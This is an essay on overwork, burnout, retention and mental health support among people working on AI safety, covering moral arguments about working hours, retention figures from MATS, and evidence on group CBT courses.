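Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) concedes that giving more would have better results but denies that morality always requires it. Scheffler would let each person count her own interests more heavily than other people's, up to some limit. Suppose the researcher's lost evenings are as bad for her as losing a hundredth of a life. If she may multiply her own losses by 100, they count as one life, which is less than the eight she would save, so she has to keep working. If she may multiply them by 1,000, they count as ten, and she can go home. Scheffler did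 not fix the number, and a multiplier that is large enough for famine relief may be too small when the alternative is extinction.

### Whether longer hours do more good

A committed researcher may find none of these replies persuasive. But her argument also assumes that working more achieves more, which is a question of fact.

Spencer Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that even an athlete who cared only about winning at the Olympics wouldn't push her body to its limit every day, because she would get injured. She would take days off and vary her training. An AI researcher makes the same comparison in Interconnects' *Burning out*, and suspects that without rest, thinking suffers even sooner than physical performance, with tired researchers taking narrower and less creative approaches.

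The best-known study of hours and output, economist John Pencavel's *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), analysed records of British munitions factory workers from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week and more slowly after that. At 70 hours, workers produced little more than they did at 56.

Research is very different from filling shells. A tired researcher can still answer emails, but she may choose the wrong experiment and waste a month on it. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant was sure that people become much less productive after 40 hours a week, and that any gain from longer hours disappears after about twelve weeks. Another had worked far longer hours for much more than twelve weeks, and thought that the evidence for such limits should count for less than a person's own experience. A third said they had worked as hard as they could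 since 2015, and that whether they did 50 or 70 hours in a week depended mostly on what their projects required.

Holidays are easier to justify. Someone who takes two more weeks off works 48 weeks a year instead of 50, and she gets the same amount done if the rest makes her just over 4% more productive in the remaining weeks. The evidence is against working as hard as possible all the time, but it doesn't support one limit for everybody.

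### Sprinting when time is short

People with very short AI timelines can reply that athletes rest to prepare for later races. If AI will do all the research by next Christmas, it hardly matters whether a human researcher burns out in 2029.

In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, Anna Salamon (2022) sets two conditions for borrowing from the future in this way. The emergency has to be short, since missing a night's sleep may help someone who has five hours left but not someone who has a year. The person also has to know what to do. For example, a homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage can sensibly take a second job that leaves her exhausted. Nobody has such a clear plan for AI risk, so Salamon thinks most people would help more by staying curious, healthy and able to change course.

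Whether sprinting is worthwhile depends on how long the emergency lasts. In an invented example, a researcher produces 20% more than usual for nine months, then burns out and works at half her normal speed. After nine months she is 1.8 months' work ahead, but she then loses half a month's work every month. If the emergency lasts longer than about twelve and a half months from when she started, she would have done more by keeping to her normal pace.

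Twelve and a half months is close to some current forecasts for AGI. In November 2026 Jurković put the median date at around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. That leaves an even chance that AGI takes longer, and a researcher who has burned out by then will have little to contribute when events may be moving fastest. When first writing about three-year timelines, Jurković advised people to "speedrun everything" by skipping the intermediate steps in a career, but to keep the same healthy habits as on a ten-year timeline. In a later post, Jurković urged people in non-technical roles to switch to lobbying that could produce a pause or slowdown within 6 to 12 months, which changes what they work on but not how many hours they work.

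People have also been wrong before about how long they would need to work this intensely. One person who started in 2009 planned to work hard for five or perhaps ten years, and thought it was fine to cut corners because others would soon be doing nearly all the work. But today they still consider their own contribution significant. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes a related assumption, that people can do the most good by planning for the case in which AI arrives soon.

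A sprint makes sense for a task with a real deadline, such as a vote in three weeks or a safety test before a model's release, if the person can recover afterwards. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* warns that a permanent sense of having little time can also lead people to stay in the wrong job or spend money they later wish they had kept.

### Guilt and the wish for admiration

People may overwork to win approval or compete with their peers, as well as to do the most good. In the interview with Greenberg, Luisa Rodriguez said she had always told herself she worked hard purely for impact, but on reflection, part of her wanted people to admire her for it and part of her wanted to be a good student in her manager's eyes. Greenberg thought that a community that values hard work can end up competing over who can "grind themselves the hardest", even past the point where anyone admires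 it.

Both also like to feel special, which Greenberg saw as a risk. He imagined three people knocking one another over, each trying to be the one who rescues a drowning child. Someone who only wants the child to survive should be just as pleased if another person does the rescuing. A researcher can ask herself whether she would be glad to see a rival solve her problem next week.

Rodriguez acknowledged a difficulty for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to be more ambitious because the problems are hard. Someone who believes that she in particular could make the difference will also feel guilty about every free evening. Rodriguez suspected she would be happier if she thought of herself as one person playing a small part, but this seemed to conflict with the organisation's message.

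Guilt can be an effective motive, at least for a while. Greenberg borrowed the term "dirty fuel" for driving oneself with harsh self-criticism. Many high achievers rely on it and are afraid to stop, because it is how they have always got things done. He suggested first trying curiosity or collaboration as motives on less important tasks. He also described an exercise by the psychiatrist David Burns, who asks patients to imagine a dial that controls how strongly they feel an emotion. Rodriguez had been arguing that constant fear was proportionate to the danger, but realised she would turn hers down almost to zero.

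The therapist in 80,000 Hours' *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges* struggles with the belief that any unused energy is a moral error. She finds the logic appealing, but anyone who follows it uses up their strength as soon as it returns. They are always close to exhaustion and need longer breaks when something goes wrong.

Other effective altruists have proposed alternatives to the rule of doing as much as possible. *Escaping the anxiety trap* points out that the rule has no end, because however much people do today, an equally large amount remains tomorrow. It advises drawing a line and leaving undone whatever falls below it. In *You're Enough*, a productivity coach who works under 40 hours a week because of chronic illness compares work with donations. The coach admires people who give away half their income but doesn't expect it, and still deeply respects those who give 10%.

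Salamon wants people in AI safety to pursue their romantic hopes and have children if they wish to. Many people have told her that they lost their serious hobbies to effective altruism or AI safety. She suspects that people who set aside their deepest personal goals also damage their ability to care about anything else, though she calls this the hardest of her opinions to justify. She defends hobbies and children partly because they are useful, while Wolf thinks people have good reason to want such things whether or not they are useful.

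### When the work achieves nothing or does harm

All these arguments depend on the work being helpful, and one former employee of an effective altruism organisation has described concluding that it wasn't. The writer left, burned out and disillusioned, in the month FTX collapsed. By then OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders had read the same warnings about AI, were beginning to race each other. It seemed to the writer that all the money and effort spent on AI safety had mainly sped up AI. The writer felt guilty for years about leaving but no longer does, and doesn't want to have a big impact without being certain that it would be good.

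*A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) lists several ways safety work could backfire, including campaigns that turn the public against the cause, badly designed regulation, and research that speeds up AI development by making AI more useful. It also notes that people concerned about AI safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The essay quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of what is now Coefficient Giving, who is glad to work on AI safety but thinks the chance that his actions help is probably below 51%. Another person, who builds AI at Anthropic believing that this reduces the risk, put the chance that doing so is a terrible mistake at around 25%.

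Such doubts greatly change the researcher's calculation. The table assumes that a year of her evenings changes the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million, and that the work does as much harm if it backfires as good if it succeeds.

| Risk of extinction | Chance that her work helps | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 8 |
| 10% | 75% | 4 |
| 10% | 51% | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.08 |
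| 0.1% | 51% | 0.0016 |

If her chance of helping is 51%, Scheffler's permission lets her go home even if she may multiply her own losses by only 100. If the risk is also just 0.1%, the work saves less than the hundredth of a life she loses by doing it, so even Singer would let her go home. If her chance of helping is below 50%, she does harm on average and should stop, however much she would lose by stopping. Counting everyone who might live in future would multiply every figure, perhaps enormously, but the figures all depend on a tiny effect that nobody can measure.

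Critics who think the risk is overstated would choose the lower rows. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* criticises people who predict AGI for repeatedly postponing the date, and urges them to rethink the question from scratch. That criticism fits less well now, since Jurković and others have recently moved their forecasts earlier. In *the ai people have been right a lot*, a former sceptic concedes that AI has progressed even faster than the safety community expected, but treats the size of the danger as a separate question. Someone can accept that AI will soon do most jobs and still put the chance of extinction at 0.1%.

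As one reader objected, the former employee's demand for certainty is too strict, because hardly any worthwhile project could meet it. Leaving can also hand decisions to people who worry less. Another reader preferred smaller projects with visible results, which let people discover their mistakes within months. *A simple argument for trying less hard* concludes that the harder people push towards a goal, the more they bend the evidence to justify it and the less time they have to notice that they are doing harm. A reader replied that questioning one's own direction also takes hard work. Both can be right if she spends some of those evenings checking whether her project helps.

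### What recruiters owe the people they persuade

Recruiting and training projects have led many people into the field, so recruiters share responsibility for what happens next, including when it goes wrong.

An anonymous account, which a reader posted with permission under the 80,000 Hours interview with Boettcher, shows how badly leaving a career for the cause can go. The respondent had enjoyed working with children until a reading group and a fellowship in 2020 convinced them that effective altruism needed them. They left, and were unhappy and unproductive for years. They then found that they were no longer as good at their old job, and that the family support they had counted on was gone too. When a survey asked them to put a value on their involvement, they wanted to answer minus $100,000, and they would pay about a third of everything they own to undo it.

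The respondent doesn't say that they worked on AI, and one story can't show how often this happens. But their complaint applies to AI safety too. Recruiters count career changes as successes, and would have counted the respondent's. The respondent also once heard an organiser of AI-related projects call it stupid to suggest that someone should quit work that was making them miserable and getting nowhere.

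A recruiter usually knows more than the recruit about the odds, and should disclose them before anyone resigns. A programme can publish how many applicants it accepts, how many former participants have paid work a year later, and how many it has lost touch with. Recruiters should also admit that they don't know whether the work lowers the risk. The respondent suggested asking people to try a project alongside their current job first, and inviting somebody with an ordinary career to argue against the change. Both would take little effort, and the trial would also give the recruit some evidence about whether she is good at the work.

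Some recruiters may fear that warnings will put off people who could help prevent a catastrophe. Singer discussed a similar worry, that people will give up on morality if they hear that it is too demanding. He doubted this, but treated it as a factual question that bears on what we should demand of others, not on what we ought to do ourselves. So a recruiter can hold herself to a severe standard without demanding it of a 20-year-old who is thinking of leaving university. She certainly shouldn't present a hunger strike as the natural next step for someone who cares enough.

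What recruiters owe people afterwards should depend on how much they influenced the decision. Someone who writes a career guide can't look after every reader, but an organiser who spent six months persuading one person to resign owes that person honest advice about when to stop, introductions to employers outside the field, and perhaps money while they look for work. At $4,000 a month, supporting 100 people for six months would cost $2.4 million, or about 0.13% of what the main donors were expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Some support programmes already exist, but recruits should know before they resign whether they could use one.

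## Recruiting people, keeping them and supporting them

Looking after recruits also benefits the field, because training them is expensive and those who stay longer do more work in return. MATS gives each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and provides another $8,000 a month for computing. Over ten weeks this comes to $30,000, before housing, meals, travel and staff time. That is $15,000 per year of work if the fellow then spends two years in the field, or $7,500 if they stay for four.

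### What longer stays would achieve

When a workforce is at a steady size, that size equals the number of people who join each year times the average number of years they stay. If 100 people join each year and stay for two years on average, the field has 200 workers. If they stay for four years, it has 400, with no extra recruiting.

The field could also reach 400 people by recruiting 200 a year who stay for two years. The table compares the two methods, assuming that people are equally likely to leave at any point. The third column shows how large a workforce of 200 would be two years after the change.

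| Entrants and average stay | Eventual workforce | Workforce after two years | Eventual number with over three years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a year, two years | 200 | 200 | 45 |
| 100 a year, four years | 400 | 280 | 190 |
| 200 a year, two years | 400 | 325 | 90 |

Extra recruiting increases the workforce faster than longer stays do, which matters to anyone who expects AGI within two years. Longer stays eventually produce about twice as many experienced people, the group employers told MATS they lacked most. A newcomer also can't learn in a few months what a colleague learned in five years, so replacing someone who burns out takes longer than filling the post.

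The arithmetic assumes that there are jobs for everyone who wants to stay and that every extra year is a benefit. But someone who is miserable and unsuited to the work may do better to leave after six months.

### How many people stay

The main figure on retention comes from MATS, which stated in an advert for its ninth programme that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. MATS gave no response rate and didn't explain how it had traced them. A later advert, for summer 2026, put the figure at about 80% of alumni, without the cut-off date. The cut-off matters because most fellows go straight on to an extension, so without it recent fellows would count as having stayed only because their funding had not yet run out.

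MATS's 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes reported a 46% response rate. Of the 72 people who responded, 78% (about 56) were working on AI alignment. Across all alumni, roughly 157 people, the share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment and 90% if all of them were.

Those two figures imply careers of very different lengths. If both described people two years after training, and people left at a steady rate, the average stay would be about 19 years with 90% remaining and two years with 36% remaining. With 80% remaining, it would be nine years. In practice people probably leave fastest at the start, when many can't find a job, so those who get through the first year may stay longer than these averages suggest.

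The 2025 survey has too few early alumni for a precise estimate. According to MATS, only ten respondents had last taken part in summer 2023, and nine of them worked at an AI safety organisation. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share working at one could be as low as 56%.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that remaining in the field may mostly mean moving from one temporary position to another. The 2024 survey partly supports this, since independent researchers made up more than a third of those who had remained. One of MATS's directors has said that 63% of past fellows applied for funding to continue independently as soon as the programme ended.

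A retention figure would be more useful if it separated permanent staff, people on fixed contracts, grantees, students and the unemployed. Somebody on a third six-month grant is rightly counted as working on AI risk, but they have had little chance to learn how to run a team and may leave as soon as a grant falls through.

### Changing jobs and thinking about leaving

A researcher who moves from one safety non-profit to another stays in the field, but an engineer who transfers from an AI company's safety team to its product team leaves it without changing employer. Such moves out of the field seem to have been rare among MATS alumni, since only one of the 72 respondents in 2024 worked on making AI more capable. However, people who had switched may have been less inclined to answer.

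Some people also leave temporarily. If a policy analyst spends a year recovering from burnout and then comes back, a survey taken during that year would count her as lost.

In Spencer Greenberg's survey, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. People who consider leaving may stay, so this figure is compatible with almost any rate of departure. If only people who have considered it leave, and a tenth of them do so each year, the field loses 4.5% of its workers annually and the average stay is about 22 years. If half of them leave each year, the field loses 22.5% and the average stay is under four and a half years.

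### Who can afford to join

Personal costs affect who applies as well as who stays. Surveys of people in the field can't measure the effect on who applies, because they miss everyone who looked at the pay or the location and decided not to apply.

The best demographic figures again come from MATS, whose co-director Ryan Kidd gave some in a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The median fellow is 27, though one recent participant was about 55 to 60. About 20% have no bachelor's degree, and 15% already have a doctorate. Around half of the fellows are international. Those who can't get an American visa may be able to work from London, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*. Remote places are open only to exceptional candidates, which is hard on anyone who can't leave home for ten weeks.

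No fellowship seems to publish figures on savings, partners or children. The effect of savings is easy to illustrate, however. Two invented applicants win the same MATS place at $5,000 a month, then spend sixteen weeks looking for work:

- A 24-year-old spends $1,000 a month during the fellowship, because housing and meals are free, and $2,500 a month afterwards. She saves about $9,200 on the programme and spends about $9,200 on the job search, so she ends up where she started.
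- A 41-year-old has to contribute $8,000 a month to a mortgage, childcare and other family costs wherever she is living. She runs $6,900 short during the fellowship and needs another $29,500 for the job search, a total of about $36,500.

The older applicant may be the better researcher, but she can accept only if she has savings or a partner who can pay more of the bills. Her partner would also have to look after the children alone for ten weeks. A funder could cover her shortfall for a little more than MATS spends on one fellow's stipend and computing. That might be good value if she could later supervise five people.

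People in the field tend to be young, and only partly because of who can afford to join. Kidd thought young people had an advantage because they were used to the newest AI tools, while older professionals might work somewhere that didn't use them. Many experienced people also like their careers, and stand to lose seniority and contacts by leaving. A field that attracts mostly people in their twenties will be short of managers.

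### Bureaucracy and weak management

Experienced people also care about what a workplace is like. In late 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy about the country's planned AI Safety Institute. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), 90% said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker, and more than half said they wouldn't take a job there if its funding were below $10 million a year. The biggest attraction was the chance to make strong international connections, which 67.9% said would draw them or people like them.

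The poll asked people about an employer that didn't yet exist. Hardly anyone would call an "overly bureaucratic" workplace appealing, but some of the 90% might still accept a good offer from one. The answer about funding is more informative because it includes a specific sum. It suggests that many specialists would rather stay where they are than join an institute too small to do serious work.

Bureaucracy can also stop employers from hiring people they want. Some of the larger organisations MATS interviewed had the capacity to take on more staff but could not because of internal limits on headcount.

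Small organisations can have the opposite problem of too little management. The participant in the Generator Residency who wrote about life after joining the field found that several residents were surprised when senior people they worked with failed at basic things. The senior people set unclear expectations, sometimes communicated poorly, and forgot tasks that weren't urgent. Some of them were very effective in a crisis but much less reliable in an ordinary week.

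The writer suspected that a field preoccupied with catastrophe rewards people for rushing to urgent problems and undervalues clear instructions, useful feedback and keeping promises. This wastes a lot of time. If thirty residents on a ten-week programme each lose a week because they don't know what their manager wants, the programme loses thirty weeks of work, the equivalent of three places.

Someone who has spent ten years in a good newsroom, law firm or security team may conclude that the field is badly run. The writer also worried that programmes for mid-career professionals offer retreats, introductions and grants without a suitable job at the end. The essay's case is plausible, but it draws on one summer and doesn't describe anyone who turned down or left a job for these reasons, so it doesn't show how many experienced recruits the field loses.

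Rapid growth probably makes management worse. Kidd said that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and believed that one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Meeting each of 18 people for an hour a week would take nearly half of a 40-hour week. Kidd also said that the Anthropic team was tripling every year. At that rate, at least two-thirds of its members have been there for less than a year.

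### How much work the field loses

The August 2026 post that used Greenberg's survey to argue that AI safety had a mental health problem also estimated how much output the field was losing as a result. The estimate, which the writer got from an AI model, was 6 to 7% of total output, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between about 3% and 13%. The writer had only skimmed the model's reasoning but thought the conclusion reasonable, and guessed that the real loss was larger.

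The simplest estimate of this kind multiplies the share of people affected by the output each of them loses. In Greenberg's survey, 52% reported at least moderate harm to their effectiveness. For the overall loss to be 6.5%, each of them would have to lose an eighth of their output. The table shows how changing either assumption affects the estimate.

| Share of people affected | Output each of them loses | Output the field loses |
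|---|---|---|
| 52% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| 35% (if affected people were twice as likely to answer the survey) | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| 68% (if they were half as likely to answer) | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| 52% | 6% | 3.1% |
| 52% | 25% | 13% |
| 52% | 35% | 18% |

The loss per person matters most, because nobody has measured it in this field and it could fall anywhere in a wide range. The 35% in the last row comes from Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health courses for effective altruists and describes it as the most that unmet needs could reduce someone's productivity. If that figure holds for most of those affected, the estimate's upper limit of 13% is too low.

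Time is a further complication. If the average person is affected for only four months in twelve, a 6.5% loss shrinks to about 2%.

Some of the loss would happen in any job. *The impact of productivity loss from presenteeism and absenteeism on mental health* (2025) covers 27,507 people in Japan, recruited to match the population by age, gender and region. It put the national cost of people working less well because of mental health problems at $46.73 billion, or roughly 1% of Japan's annual output. The estimate for AI safety is several times higher, but the two methods are so different that we can't use the gap to work out how much of the loss is due to working on AI risk.

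Estimates like this often leave out the work lost when people quit. If five in every hundred people leave each year from exhaustion, and each post takes six months to fill, the vacancies alone reduce the field's output by 2.5%. Replacements also need time to become as good as the people who left.

If the 6.5% is right, a field of 1,100 full-time workers loses the work of about 70 people. Each percentage point equals the work of 11 people, or $2.2 million a year at $200,000 per person. This roughly agrees with the writer's guess that reducing the loss by a point would be worth at least millions of dollars. The figure is good enough to justify testing some cheap forms of support, but not to choose between them.

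### Therapists and coaches

Effective altruists have several lists of therapists and coaches who know the movement. One of them, the Mental Health Navigator, has about 80 providers. A directory can save someone from having to explain AI risk from scratch, or from seeing a therapist who treats the fear as a symptom. How much it helps depends on whether the entries are up to date and the therapists are taking new clients. The August post describes using such lists to look for a therapist and not finding them especially helpful. Nobody seems to have studied whether people who use them get better care than people who search on their own.

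Some staff may hesitate to see an outside therapist because they have signed confidentiality agreements and are unsure how much they can reveal about what is worrying them. It is unclear whether any company forbids such conversations. An employer could easily resolve this doubt by telling staff what they may discuss with a therapist.

### Group therapy courses

Rethink Wellbeing's main course, the CBT Lab, is the best-studied support for people in this field. It teaches cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. About five or six people meet online for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks, and again in week twelve. A volunteer trained by Rethink Wellbeing leads each session, and a clinical psychologist supervises. Including reading and exercises, the course takes four or five hours a week. Rethink Wellbeing says the winter 2026–27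 course is free apart from a $200 deposit, which participants get back if they attend at least eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys.

*Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the standard course in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 218 participants came from the effective altruism community, not specifically from AI safety. Before the course, their average depression score on the 24-point PHQ-8 scale was between 8.6 and 9.9, just below the usual threshold for screening positive. It fell by between 1.9 and 2.6 points. Anxiety also fell each year, though only the 2025 fall was statistically significant. Wellbeing and productivity improved moderately.

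None of this shows that the course caused the improvement, because there was no untreated control group. People tend to sign up for help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better twelve weeks later anyway. Rethink Wellbeing acknowledges that it had no such group and that its figures aren't causal estimates. It calls one part of the research a "controlled clinical trial", but that part compared three versions of the course, which participants chose for themselves. In that comparison, people on a version with less guidance attended 51% of sessions, compared with 81% on the standard course, but Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much the two groups improved.

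The group's claims about productivity need more caution. Its operations lead has said that the course can add 4 to 8 productive hours a week, and Rethink Wellbeing reports about 8 extra hours for 2025, of which about 6 were "impactful". In an earlier analysis of 42 participants, more than half of a similar gain came from working longer. Their average working week rose from 23 hours to 28, and they felt less impaired while working, which the analysis counted as another 3.6 hours.

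Someone who works 23 hours a week because of depression may be very glad to manage 28. But the result is weak evidence of how the course would affect a researcher who already works 60 hours. If it persuaded her to cut back to 45, this method could record the change as a loss, even if she slept properly for the first time in a year and stayed in the field five years longer.

*Rethink Wellbeing*, a profile of the group of that name, equates helping 150 people with adding 30 full-time staff. This holds if each person gains 8 hours a week, since 150 × 8 is 1,200 hours, the weekly total for 30 people working 40 hours each. The estimate assumes that the course caused the whole gain and that the gain lasts. If the true effect were one hour a week, 150 people would add the equivalent of fewer than four full-time staff, and each participant would need about a year to make up the roughly 50 hours the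 course takes.

### Controlled trials of similar courses

Trials elsewhere suggest that courses like the CBT Lab can help, but probably by less than comparing participants before and after would imply. Trimpop and colleagues (2026) tested online programmes for people waiting to start psychotherapy. Participants improved significantly, but so did the control group. The programmes had a small extra benefit for managing emotions, and otherwise seemed no better than waiting.

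*A Group-Facilitated, Internet-Based Intervention to Promote Mental Health and Well-Being* reports a more encouraging result from a trial of an online group course for vulnerable university students, a format fairly close to the CBT Lab's. Compared with students on a waiting list, participants improved in wellbeing, resilience, depression and anxiety, with a medium-sized effect on wellbeing.

The method a support group uses may matter more than meeting other people. Yim, Kim and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Online Self-Help Group* (2026), randomly assigned Koreans with depressive symptoms to either seven peer-led online group sessions of CBT or a CBT app. Depression fell by similar amounts with both, though only the group participants had a significant fall in suicidal thoughts. The researchers recruited the trial's waiting-list group separately, so it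 is a weaker comparison.

Few trials of psychological support measure its effect on people's work. *Improving Employee Well-Being and Effectiveness* pools controlled studies of online psychological programmes in workplaces. Guided programmes improved effectiveness at work by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. Self-guided programmes had a similar average effect, but it could have been due to chance. In *The Effectiveness and Mechanisms of Action of App-Based Interventions*, a randomised trial, self-guided CBT raised workplace wellbeing scores by almost 4 points compared with a waiting list, though the true gain could have been anywhere from less than 1 point to nearly 7.

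Productivity among CBT Lab participants rose by 0.37 to 0.52 standard deviations. If the course works as well as the average guided workplace programme, it caused between half and three-quarters of that rise. This comparison is rough because the studies used different measures of work and calculated effects differently.

A better test would be easy to design. Rethink Wellbeing could randomly assign half of its applicants to start now and half to start three months later, then compare the two groups just before the second one begins. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27 standard deviations, it would need about 215 people in each group. The total of 430 is about twice as many as took part in the evaluation over three years, though adjusting for how people felt at the start would reduce the number needed.

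The trial should also record who is still in the field two years later. Rethink Wellbeing reports that 30% of participants felt more committed to their effective altruist work after the course, but it isn't known whether they stayed longer.

### Employers, colleagues and funders

Employers can pay for therapy, give staff time off for it and let them attend without telling their manager. The August post's writer had the impression that many AI safety organisations already offer good mental health benefits, but nobody seems to have counted them. Rethink Wellbeing is considering offering its courses through employers. The workplace trials suggest a small average benefit, but they can't show whether staff would use a service their employer had arranged, especially if they feared that using it might affect their next contract.

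Peer groups cost very little. Some effective altruists have set up small groups that meet regularly for mutual support, and others have suggested sports teams for AI safety staff in the Bay Area. A commenter from another safety-critical industry recalled working groups where people from rival organisations discussed similar technical problems. The groups made the commenter feel less alone with a difficult problem, though they weren't meant as emotional support. No controlled studies have tested any of these in AI safety.

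Peer groups carry a risk in a field where colleagues are often also friends and housemates. One LessWrong commenter warned that if the same people provide someone's research team, career advice and emotional support, the result can resemble a cult. A group that includes people from other professions would reduce this overlap, and its members wouldn't be competing for the same jobs.

Training managers might prevent problems that therapy can only treat. Among academic postdocs, support from a mentor was associated with better mental health, and a manager can also set clear priorities and avoid sending messages late at night. Kidd described making time for this by separating research supervision from people management, so that a brilliant scientist doesn't have to be good at both. MATS does this by giving fellows a research manager as well as a mentor. In its 2025 survey, 13 alumni said one-to-one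 support from staff had helped them, compared with 32 who named better research or technical skills. These answers don't show whether the support reduced strain, and nobody seems to have tested manager training in this field.

Funding is available for such projects. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund pays for the CBT Lab. The August post suggested that organisers of new projects apply to a call for proposals from Coefficient Giving. It also advised grant applicants to ask for extra money for their own mental health support. Funders could ask for evidence that a service works by making larger grants depend on a trial with a control group.

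*Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* lists several missing services, including structured therapy before people get into difficulty, and guesses that about $300,000 would pay for all of them. That is only 0.05% of what the main donors gave to AI safety in 2025. Rethink Wellbeing says coaching or therapy costs $100 to $200 an hour, so $300,000 would buy about 2,000 hours, or ten sessions each for 200 people. That would help many of the people struggling now, but wouldn't provide lasting care for everyone.

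### Why coaches have spare time

Therapists and coaches who know the field may be less busy than the number of people struggling would suggest. One coach, who has worked professionally for nearly five years, has had only about a dozen enquiries from effective altruists outside conferences and took on fewer than half of them. About 120 people belong to an online channel for the movement's coaches and therapists, and this coach believes there is plenty of capacity. However, Rethink Wellbeing reports that 74% of effective altruists affected by poor mental health have unmet needs.

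The gap may be smaller than it looks. The coach described their approach to business as low-pressure, so other coaches may be fully booked. Coaches can't treat depression unless they are qualified therapists, and a therapist with free hours may not have a licence to see patients in another state or country. Someone who ticks "burnout" in a survey may want a longer contract or a better manager rather than someone to talk to.

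The price of therapy puts some people off. A fellow with a $5,000 monthly stipend would spend 13% of it on weekly sessions at $150 each. But the CBT Lab is free and its organisers say they still struggle to reach people, so price can't be the only obstacle.

The organisers think many people don't hear about the course. They advertise mainly on forums, in Slack groups and through organisations where they know someone, so they would miss a policy analyst who uses none of these. They also often meet effective altruists who are averse to looking after themselves. Someone who feels guilty about a free evening may find it hard to justify spending five hours a week on her own mental health. Promising that she will get eight extra hours of work done is one way to persuade her, but it also reinforces the belief that she needs to be productive to deserve help.

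An employer could find out which of these obstacles matters most by removing them one at a time. It could first tell all staff about a free therapy service, then let them use it during working hours, and later add a choice of therapists who don't report to anyone at the organisation. If few people have signed up by then, the employer should ask whether staff would prefer fewer deadlines.
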